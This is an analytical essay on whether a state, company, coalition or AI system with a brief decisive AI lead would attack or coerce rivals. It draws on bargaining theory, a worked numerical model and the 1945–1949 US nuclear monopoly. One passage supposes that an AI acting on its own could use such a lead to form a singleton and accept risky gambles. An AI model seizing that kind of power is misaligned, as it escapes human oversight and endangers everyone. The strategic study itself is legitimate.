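# Incentives for an AI frontrunner to disarm rivals during a brief decisive lead

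## What a brief decisive lead is, and what disarming a rival means

In writing on AI strategy, the frontrunner is the state, company, coalition or AI system that has the most capable AI at a given time. A brief decisive lead is a period in which the frontrunner could overpower all its rivals combined, but expects to lose that advantage if it doesn't act. Since at least 2011, researchers have asked whether a frontrunner with such a lead would use force, sabotage or threats to keep its rivals from catching up.

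Suppose country A's AI systems do most of its scientific and military research. Its nearest rival, B, is a few months behind, and A's government expects B to catch up within a year. For now, A's planners think they could wreck B's data centres from a distance, and perhaps find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers that carry B's nuclear weapons. In a year they will no longer think so, and B may be able to do the same to A. Before then, A can attack, threaten to attack, use its strength to get terms from B that it could not get later, or let the opportunity pass. Nothing like this has happened with AI, and A's planners might be wrong about any of it.

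### How a few months could become a large gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. An intelligence explosion might lead quickly from one to the other. It is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems helps to design the next, which is better at designing the one after. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop that could run through hardware as well as software, since AI could improve chips and help factories make them faster. The paper adds that the heavy use of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably already an early stage of this process.

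An intelligence explosion would make a lead of a few months matter much more. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI up without agreeing to slow down. At ten times the ordinary pace, a rival six months behind would be five years behind in ordinary terms, and further behind if the pace were rising. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) built their account of an AI arms race on this point. Rivals only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind until their own explosions began, and a lead of many generations is much more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. Shulman and Armstrong didn't think leads of a few months were far-fetched. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs three to eight years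 apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project.

All of this depends on how fast AI improves. Early writers on the subject imagined a jump from human level to strong superintelligence in hours or weeks. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* estimates months to years for systems that descend from today's language models, which is slow enough for several projects to take off side by side without any of them getting far ahead. Until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving it, most of the project's progress comes from the outside world, which is improving about as fast. So the gap between leader and rival becomes large only if the leader passes that point well before the rival does.

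Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons why the lead would end. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier, partly because a follower can use the leader's models. A well-resourced rival may also steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what a trained system has learned. They offer these as reasons to doubt that anyone will get a decisive lead, but anyone who does get one would have the same reasons to expect it to be short.

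### What makes an advantage decisive

Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him as saying that an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom separately asks whether the holder would go on to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world. Duration becomes relevant with the singleton, which would result from using the advantage.

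Some later writers include duration in the definition. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Under a similar definition in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the leader can maintain or even increase its lead for as long as it likes.

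Read strictly, these definitions make a brief decisive lead a contradiction in terms. But they do not distinguish between how long an advantage lasts if its holder does nothing and how long it lasts if its holder uses it. Country A's advantage disappears in a year if A does nothing, but it might last indefinitely if A destroys B's AI programme and prevents B from rebuilding it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the idea that a leader could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. This conversion is usually called lock-in. It is therefore better to call an advantage decisive if its holder can impose its will on all rivals together, and to ask separately whether the advantage lasts.

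Only a lead that will end creates pressure to act. If A's advantage were permanent, A could spend a year learning more about B and trying diplomacy, lose little by waiting, and still have every option it has today. If the advantage will run out in a year, waiting that long is the same as deciding not to attack. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes the stronger claim that an actor willing to use such an advantage has a strong incentive to take the first workable one, because rivals may catch up and a second chance may never come. The time limit creates the incentive, but concluding that A will attack requires further premises, chiefly that A and B cannot strike a bargain that B will still keep once it is strong (the commitment problem).

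The pressure to act depends on how long the holder expects its lead to last, and that expectation may be mistaken. Patell and Guest mention compounding effects that could turn a small American lead in AI into a much larger one. They also allow that a decisive advantage might be temporary, because rivals catch up or find strengths outside AI. A government that believed in compounding would have little reason to hurry even if its lead were about to close, and one that wrongly thought its lead was closing would still feel the full pressure.

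The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, since the holder may also need to be safe from attack. The United States and Russia have been able to destroy each other for decades, but neither has had a decisive advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds "plausible political will" to the definition, so a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity might count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Including political will makes sense when sorting weapons by how much they should worry us, but not when asking whether a frontrunner would attack, because it settles part of the answer by definition.

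### Three things a leader might do to a rival

Disarming a rival means removing its ability to build competing AI, its ability to retaliate militarily, or both. People also use the word loosely to mean ending the rival's political independence, which is a different and much larger undertaking.

Stopping an AI project is the smallest of these aims. A could attack B's data centres, corrupt its training runs, or cut off its supply of advanced chips, a large share of which comes from Taiwan. A might not need to attack anything if it used coercive nonproliferation, which means using threats, denial of inputs or imposed inspections to keep others from acquiring a capability. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* even counts an enforceable treaty with strong punishments for defectors as a form of this, because it would leave the leaders of the joint project in control of the technology. All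 these methods leave B with its army and missiles, so it can retaliate, and it can rebuild unless A keeps up the pressure. Rendall and colleagues also think it unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough to stop a project.

B has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. A counterforce strike targets those forces rather than cities. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an attacker can defeat B's nuclear deterrent by leaving its leaders unable or unwilling to order retaliation, by destroying the weapons before B can launch them, or by making the harm from retaliation too small to matter, for instance with missile defences and shelters. Patell and Guest say the attacker need only reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level, but they add that even this would require many demanding technical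 conditions to hold at once.

Analogies from conventional war are of limited help in judging whether an AI lead would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival. *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares a lead of one to three years on superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000. It claims that the AI advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the tank losses aren't evidence for that claim. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

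The Gulf War also left Saddam Hussein in power, which brings out how far military defeat is from the end of a country's independence. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which a state uses an AI-enabled advantage to undermine another country's very survival. Restraint, in their sense, is choosing not to do this despite having the power. Superior force has often failed to deliver much less than trampling. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still could not get the political result it wanted. (Iraq is a doubtful member of the list, since the 2003 invasion did remove the government it was meant to remove. What came afterwards fits better.)

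A may want only the first of these things, but B has no good way of knowing that. Once A has shut down B's AI programme, B has lost its best chance of catching up, and only A's restraint protects it from the rest. B could therefore reasonably treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on its survival.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, when no attack by the other side is imminent. For example, A might bomb B's data centres because B will draw level next spring. A preemptive attack is launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike, as when A bombs B's missile fields because it has seen B preparing to launch.

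Governments tend to call their attacks preemptive rather than preventive. The Bush administration framed its 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly as preemptive, and Israeli officials described their June 2025 attack on Iran the same way, although its purpose was to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons later. Writers on AI are not much more careful. Mateusz writes of a "pre-emptive" Chinese strike to stop the United States from acquiring decisive AI, which would be preventive by the ordinary definition. In a crisis, though, a preventive attack can become a preemptive one. If B fears disarmament and puts its forces on alert, A may come to believe that B is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

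B, the laggard, might launch a preventive attack to stop A, the leader, from getting a monopoly on AGI, or A might launch one to preserve a monopoly it already has. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, is based on the first kind of attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for such wars. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought a war to preserve a monopoly was more likely than a war to prevent one.

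That ranking is a judgement about imagined cases, and there has been no AGI monopoly to test it against, but it has some merit. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI because superintelligence is still only theoretical, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. These reasons apply mostly to the laggard, which has to act before superintelligence exists. A leader already running such systems knows they are possible and has better means of attack, though both sides still face the danger of nuclear retaliation.

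### Who the frontrunner could be, and who could give the order

A state has the most ways to disarm a rival, because its leaders can order air strikes, cyberattacks or export controls, or issue an ultimatum. In the United States the order to use force would come from the president, and in China from the leadership of the Communist Party. Most of this literature focuses on the United States, partly because China's intentions are less clear. As of early 2025, Mateusz had found no clear statement from the party on whether it would pursue AI of this kind, and Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

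In the United States, companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such systems, but a company cannot order a bombing. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems to. The government can buy the capability, as it began to do with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, or it can form closer ties with the companies. Foreign governments may also assume that a company is tied to the state when it isn't. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which a Google subsidiary built, as a sign of American state power.

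It is harder to construct a case in which a company outside state control gains a decisive lead. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that private AI research might escape nationalization if an intelligence explosion came unexpectedly or if the developers stayed hidden for long enough. Even then, the company would start small. In a guest section of Grace's post, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team would only need to overcome a well-chosen part of the world, such as its militaries. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

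Secrecy would also limit what such a company could do. A government can reveal a weapon to make demands, but a company couldn't do the same with a hidden drone swarm because the state would move to neutralize the swarm as soon as it knew. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* concludes that covert capabilities tend to do more harm because their owners have to use them to benefit from them.

Amodei hopes the frontrunner will be a coalition, an "entente" of democracies that together gain a clear advantage. A coalition would have the means of a state, but several governments would have to agree on the order to disarm a rival, and any of them could object or leak the plan while the lead was running out.

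The last candidate is the AI itself, acting without anyone's order. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. Attitudes to risk are part of the reason. A reader of her post suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI less averse to risk might accept it. This all applies only if the AI is a single actor. Grace notes that many different parties could hold copies of one very capable system. The system might then outperform the rest of humanity put together and still have no strategic advantage, because its copies would be working for different owners.

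## The argument for disarming rivals before the lead ends

The argument for attacking while the lead lasts has five premises. As before, A is the frontrunner, with a lead of perhaps a year, and B is its nearest rival.

1. A's lead is decisive. The main evidence is what AI could do to nuclear forces, and what the United States did and didn't get out of its nuclear monopoly after 1945.
2. The lead will end if A does nothing. Past forecasts of how soon a rival would catch up bear on this, and so does the record of attempts to keep technology from spreading.
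3. B will be dangerous once it has caught up. How dangerous depends partly on who governs B, and on how rivals have behaved after acquiring weapons that others wanted to deny them.
4. B cannot credibly promise otherwise. Treaties, inspections and assurances between rivals show how often such promises hold.
5. Acting now costs A less than the later danger would. The evidence includes the risk of nuclear retaliation, the results of attacks on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear sites, and the political and legal price of striking first.

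If all five are true and A has no better option, A gains by disarming B, which probably means disabling B's nuclear forces as well as its AI programme. This is why A's leaders might be tempted to attack. Whether they would be right to do so is a separate moral and legal question.

The temptation depends on whether A's leaders believe the premises. Karl Mueller stresses this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one may attack to prevent it.

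### Can a lead be both decisive and brief?

Experts disagree about whether any AI lead would be decisive. The first problem in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a hacking capability that could break an enemy's cyber defences in one stroke. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader, who said he had looked into the question for some time, put the chance below 10%, arguing that almost none of the proposed capabilities would reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face the same battlefield obstacles that already make decisive victory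 between great powers hard, and that preventive conflict should therefore be unlikely as long as policymakers share this view.

The shorter the lead, the less time A has to turn better AI into usable weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If that is right, a one-year lead would end before it became decisive, and A would never get to choose whether to disarm B. A lead can be both brief and decisive only if A turns it into military power faster than B catches up.

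A might try to gain the time it needs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a leader that first uses its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI development and then builds up economic, industrial and finally military superiority. In this sequence, A attacks B's AI programme before A has a decisive advantage, as part of gaining one. B could still hit back hard at that point, so the argument would depend much more on the fifth premise.

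### Why B's promises would not settle the matter

War is wasteful, so two rational governments should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asks why they sometimes can't. Delaney illustrates the puzzle with a strong country that has an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80% of the expected spoils, both would avoid the losses of a war.

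Fearon's main answers are private information and the commitment problem. Governments know things about their own strength that they have reason to hide or exaggerate, so they may disagree about who would win. Delaney thinks AI makes this worse because satellites can show a data centre's size but not which algorithms it runs. The commitment problem would remain even if A and B knew everything about each other.

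Suppose A demands that B admit inspectors and never use AI to threaten A. B is weak today and would agree to almost anything. Next year B will be strong enough to expel the inspectors, and it will have good reasons to do so. A can foresee this, so B's promise is worth little to A even if B's present leaders are sincere. B would like to bind itself, since that might save it from an attack, but no court or stronger power could enforce its promise.

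B can be a danger without ever attacking. Fearon argued that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. As Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains, the two states will still reach a settlement after the shift, because war would leave both worse off, but the settlement may be so bad for the declining state that it prefers to fight today despite the losses. So the third premise can hold even if B has no plan to conquer anyone, as long as B becomes strong enough to insist on better terms.

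A's promises to B have the same defect. If A offers to leave B alone if B gives up advanced AI, B has to trust A for as long as A stays ahead. Delaney focuses on this side of the problem. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, by cutting trade or military cooperation, but by definition they cannot punish a state with a decisive advantage. He sees this as essentially the reasoning of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed the MAIM sabotage regime.

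Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* traced several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A slow shift is easier to bargain over because the declining state can collect concessions along the way. Powell also discussed prizes that rivals supposedly cannot divide, which Fearon had listed as a third, weaker cause of war. Two states could toss a coin for such a prize, and both would prefer that to fighting if they trusted the loser to accept the result. Global supremacy looks like such a prize, but it is hard to imagine A or B accepting the result if it lost the toss.

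AI might aggravate the commitment problem by lowering the cost of war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, starts from two conditions for war between rational actors: the cost must not be overwhelming, and the two sides must be unable to reach an enforceable agreement that benefits both. It argues that AGI would make both conditions more likely to hold, partly because a government could copy an AI system at no cost. This is plausible for a war fought with software and drones, but much less so if B still has nuclear missiles.

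### A worked example

In a simple model, controlling everything that A and B are competing over is worth 1 a year. A's leaders value each year at 0.9 of the year before, so controlling it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10.

If A goes to war now, it wins everything for good with probability p1 and otherwise gets nothing. It loses c by fighting, whoever wins, so war is worth 10 × p1 − c to A. If A keeps the peace, B can concede at most everything this year, which is worth 1 to A. After that B has caught up, and A gets only a share p2 of each year, in line with its reduced strength. The later years are worth 9 in total, so peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × p2 to A.

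Suppose the total stakes are 10, and A has a 95% chance of winning a war now but expects to hold half the stakes after B catches up. War is worth 9.5 − c to A, where c is the war's cost to A, and peace is worth 5.5. A therefore prefers war if it costs less than 4, or 40% of the total stakes. If A instead expected its lead to persist and its later share to be 0.9, peace would be worth 9.1, and A would prefer war only if it cost less than 0.4. With the same lead today, the maximum cost A would accept is ten times as high when it expects to lose that lead.

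| Situation | Chance of winning now (p1) | Share after the shift (p2) | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead is about to end | 0.95 | 0.5 | 4 |
| A's lead mostly persists | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A's lead does not change at all | 0.95 | 0.95 | never pays |
| A has a modest lead and then falls behind | 0.6 | 0.15 | 3.65 |
| B, level with A now, expects A to pull far ahead | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.55 |

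In this model, a leader whose superiority will last never gains by fighting, even if war does it no harm, because its rival will concede as much as a war could win. The temptation to fight depends mainly on how much power the leader expects to lose, so a country with a modest lead is nearly as tempted as one with an overwhelming lead if it expects to fall just as far. Being far ahead matters mainly because it probably makes war less harmful, an effect the model leaves out because it takes that harm as given.

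The speed of the fall also matters, as Powell argued. If A's share dropped by 0.05 a year for nine years, B could keep conceding everything until the decline was over. Peace would then be worth about 8.1 to A, and A would gain from war only if the cost of war were below about 1.4. A rival catching up over a year during an intelligence explosion is closer to the sudden case.

The model leaves out a great deal. It has only two countries, and A has no voters, generals or allies to persuade. Both sides know p1 and p2, which real governments would have to guess. B waits for A's decision, whereas a real rival could hide its data centres or strike first.

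The assumption that victory lasts forever strengthens the case for war most. Suppose a successful attack gave A everything for only three years, including this one, after which B was level again whatever had happened. A would then gain from war only below about 0.7, and would face the same choice again in three years. This makes an expensive attack with temporary effects look unwise, but it doesn't rule out sabotage, because a limited attack on data centres would cost less than a full war.

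The cost of war may also be far too high for the argument to work. Even if A were certain to win now and certain to get nothing later, it would gain from war only if the cost were less than 9. The cost of nuclear retaliation could easily exceed nine-tenths of the value of everything a country was competing for. Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI won't end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. If he is right, the commitment problem he described still exists, but it gives A no reason to attack.

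Finally, in the model, half the stakes are worth exactly half as much as the whole. If AI makes everyone vastly richer, a government might be nearly as content with half of that wealth as with all of it, and so would risk much less to get the rest. It might be less content with half of its security.

### Whether the leader or the laggard is more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash studied the same problem for RAND without equations. Their framework, as Clark (2025) quotes it in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, which is the bad peace Fearon had in mind.

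They think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to have time to catch up, so it is under less pressure to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that persuading political leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make them better informed but also more likely to start a war.

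Burdette and Demelash used this framework to rank their three scenarios, and they judged a war to preserve an AGI monopoly more likely than a war to prevent one. The final version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps their low estimate for war overall but compares preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. The change is sensible because a state could sabotage a rival's data centre without starting a war.

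The low overall estimate makes sense because a government has to believe several things at once before it attacks. According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought that the shift would be decisive and irrevocable and would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that the attack wouldn't escalate into a general war that ended just as badly. Many governments have feared a rising rival, but far fewer have thought they could stop a nuclear-armed one by force without disastrous consequences for themselves.

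The difference between leader and laggard is harder to explain, because their motives are about equally strong. In the last row of the table, B is level with A now and expects to be left with a twentieth of the stakes once A pulls ahead. B gains from war if the losses from fighting are below 3.55, and A gains if they are below 4. If the first-mover advantage lasts, the laggard has the stronger motive, because B has good reason to stop A, while A, once ahead, has little need to attack. A has a strong motive only if its advantage would otherwise lapse and force could make it last.

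So the asymmetry probably comes from the other variables in the framework. A's AI gives it better means of attack, so the same strike is likely to work better for A and have fewer downsides. A can also see from its own system what a rival would gain from a copy, while B can only forecast this.

The ranking is still open to doubt. A leader has alternatives to force that a laggard lacks, such as withholding chips or offering access to its AI on good terms, and a desperate government may accept worse odds than a comfortable one. Burdette and Demelash also write about AGI, a monopoly on which is a weaker position than one on superintelligence, so their estimates may not apply to a frontrunner that could disarm everyone.

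If the route to AGI runs through enormous computing projects, governments can make them harder to attack by spreading the work over many hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single strike would stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, whoever is ahead. This would weaken the fifth premise without requiring rivals to trust each other, but it would do less against an attacker whose AI could reach all the sites at once.

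### Using a lead to dictate terms

The best-known case for using an AI lead is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. He described an American lead that might not last. He rated Chinese language models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected China to compete by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or the models themselves.

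Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead, spend part of that lead on making their own systems safe, and use the rest to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He didn't call for a disarming attack. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. If they accepted limits on dangerous AI, America would share the peaceful benefits and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. He thought an arms control treaty between close competitors would collapse, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead for a few months.

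He also warned of "the terrible temptation to use this power". In a footnote, he described a limited window in which everyone would have a big incentive to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before someone gained a permanent lead. The deal was meant partly to prevent last-ditch attempts by the losing side to sabotage the winner.

The deal depends on a long lead. China would negotiate because it knew it couldn't win. If B expects to catch up in a year, its best move is to stall, or to sign and cheat, and A can prevent that only by making sure B doesn't catch up. So if the lead is brief, A has to back its offer with a threat. Even if the lead is long, B would be accepting a guarantee of noninterference from a country that nobody could punish for breaking it.

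Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear nonproliferation regime as his precedent. Under it, the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. The regime has restrained many countries, but it never disarmed America's main rival, the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 and which the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized as a nuclear power. The precedent is therefore weakest for the kind of rival a frontrunner would most want to stop.

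### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

A frontrunner might not need to disarm anyone if it could become far richer than everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive advantage this way, without aggression or any breach of international norms. If so, A's later share in the worked example would stay high, and the reason for war would disappear.

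The argument relies on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Forethought models this by making a country's growth rate proportional to the size of its economy. Suppose countries A and B start with 60% and 40% of world output and each grow this way separately. By the time A's economy has grown tenfold, B's has grown only two and a half times, and A has about 86% of the total. When A's has grown a hundredfold, A has about 98%. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

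Countries that trade with each other grow together, so A has to start with more than half of world output. Otherwise, the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could pass one half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A country that decoupled from the rest would also lose access to essential products such as chipmaking machines. A's output might fall to a third for a while, but if growth were fast enough, that loss would be small compared with the dominance A gained.

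Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and companies in the leading country would compete to sell their systems abroad. These companies would value foreign factories and workers highly, so many of the new machines might end up abroad too. To prevent this, A's government would have to block sales that its own firms wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was less worried, arguing that human spies and leakers would be little use once AI systems did all the research.

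A brief lead may still not leave enough time. The same commenter thought a head start of years would definitely be enough and one of months might be. Forethought considers a hypothetical firm with a monopoly on advanced AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before it loses that monopoly. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the firm would have to double its stock every month to overtake the rest of the world.

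Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, so the firm would need almost nine years. It later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the relevant AI would be the much better systems available after a software intelligence explosion. A country starts from a stronger position than a firm. If A had a quarter of the world's capital and doubled it every year while everyone else's stayed constant, it would overtake the rest combined in about 19 months. That is too late if B catches up within 12 months, and B's capital would be growing too. With a two-year lead, the peaceful route begins to look feasible.

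A could also use its lead to claim unowned resources, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that this could make a temporary economic lead permanent. A would not have to attack anyone's territory, but it would need enough industry to claim those resources before B caught up.

Forethought deliberately set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one country from outgrowing them. That possibility matters a great deal to a frontrunner choosing between growth and attack. B would see A becoming too strong to resist and would have no promise from A that it could rely on, so B might start a war even if A chose not to.

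## Why the United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The nearest historical case to a brief decisive lead is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own, and some people inside and outside the government wanted to attack first, or at least threaten to, but President Truman did neither. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* extends the comparison to the mid-1950s because the Soviet Union had no practical way to deliver its bombs for some years after its first test. The case's relevance to an AI frontrunner depends on why the United States held back and whether its lead was ever decisive.

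### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and had almost none left. According to figures the government later declassified, it had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A large team needed days to assemble each early bomb, and in 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them.

Stalin ordered an all-out atomic programme two weeks after Hiroshima. American guesses about how long he would need varied widely. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought it might take twenty years, while the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had expected three or four. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study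 for the Pentagon, puts the common estimate at roughly ten years rather than five. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the CIA's most probable date.

American officers spent these years planning how to fight the Soviet Union. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a series of plans that all opened with a fast atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. He describes one of them, Broiler, as a plan for using atomic bombs early in a war, which would have suited a preventive war but doesn't show that anyone had decided on one. Some other writers treat Broiler as a plan for a surprise attack.

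Preventive war came closest to becoming policy through a board, chaired by MIT president Karl Compton, that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The board concluded that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and wanted the country to rethink what counted as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these paragraphs of the board's report for Truman to consider. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained that they called for a law making it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliating before an attack is at best preemption, and under a loose enough definition of aggression it becomes preventive war. Truman didn't adopt the idea.

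### Who wanted war or an ultimatum

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy who built a force meant to eventually destroy America had already committed an act of war, so destroying that force would be defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the Bikini board, also favoured preventive war. According to the Office of Net Assessment, Groves and the Air Force generals Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad argued for it at times too. Winston Churchill, then out of office, proposed in April 1948 that Britain and the United States tell the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and East Germany or see its cities destroyed.

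The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that America should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Soon after, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

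Historians have since taken this talk more seriously. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) traces the question of preventive war from 1945 to 1955, and Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) covers 1949 to 1954, when the American advantage was shrinking. Robert Jervis, introducing a roundtable on Trachtenberg's work for the online diplomatic history forum H-Diplo, noted Trachtenberg's argument that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought.

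The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made the most elaborate public argument, though scholars still disagree about what he was arguing for. In October 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation that would control atomic weapons. He argued that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join after time for reflection, and that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he suggested that a Western alliance invite Russia to join on the alliance's terms and tell it "we shall go to war with you" if it refused. He said he thought Russia would give way.

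Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three positions that critics had conflated: (1) calling for war outright; (2) calling for war unless the Soviets accepted international control, and expecting them to accept; and (3) making the same demand but expecting them to refuse. Perkins thinks Russell never took the first position and publicly held the second from 1945 to 1947. He finds the third only in a private letter of May 1948 to an American, Walter Marseille, in which Russell wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

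David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, thinks even this overstates it. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty but only wants a confession. Douglas Lackey took the opposite view. He argued that the Soviet Union was so unlikely to accept an ultimatum to give up its sovereignty that making war conditional on its refusal made almost no difference. Perkins answered that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only the right to arm and make war, and that it could have kept its socialism. Perkins later told Blitz that he didn't really care whether people called this a form of preventive war, as long as they understood what Russell had proposed.

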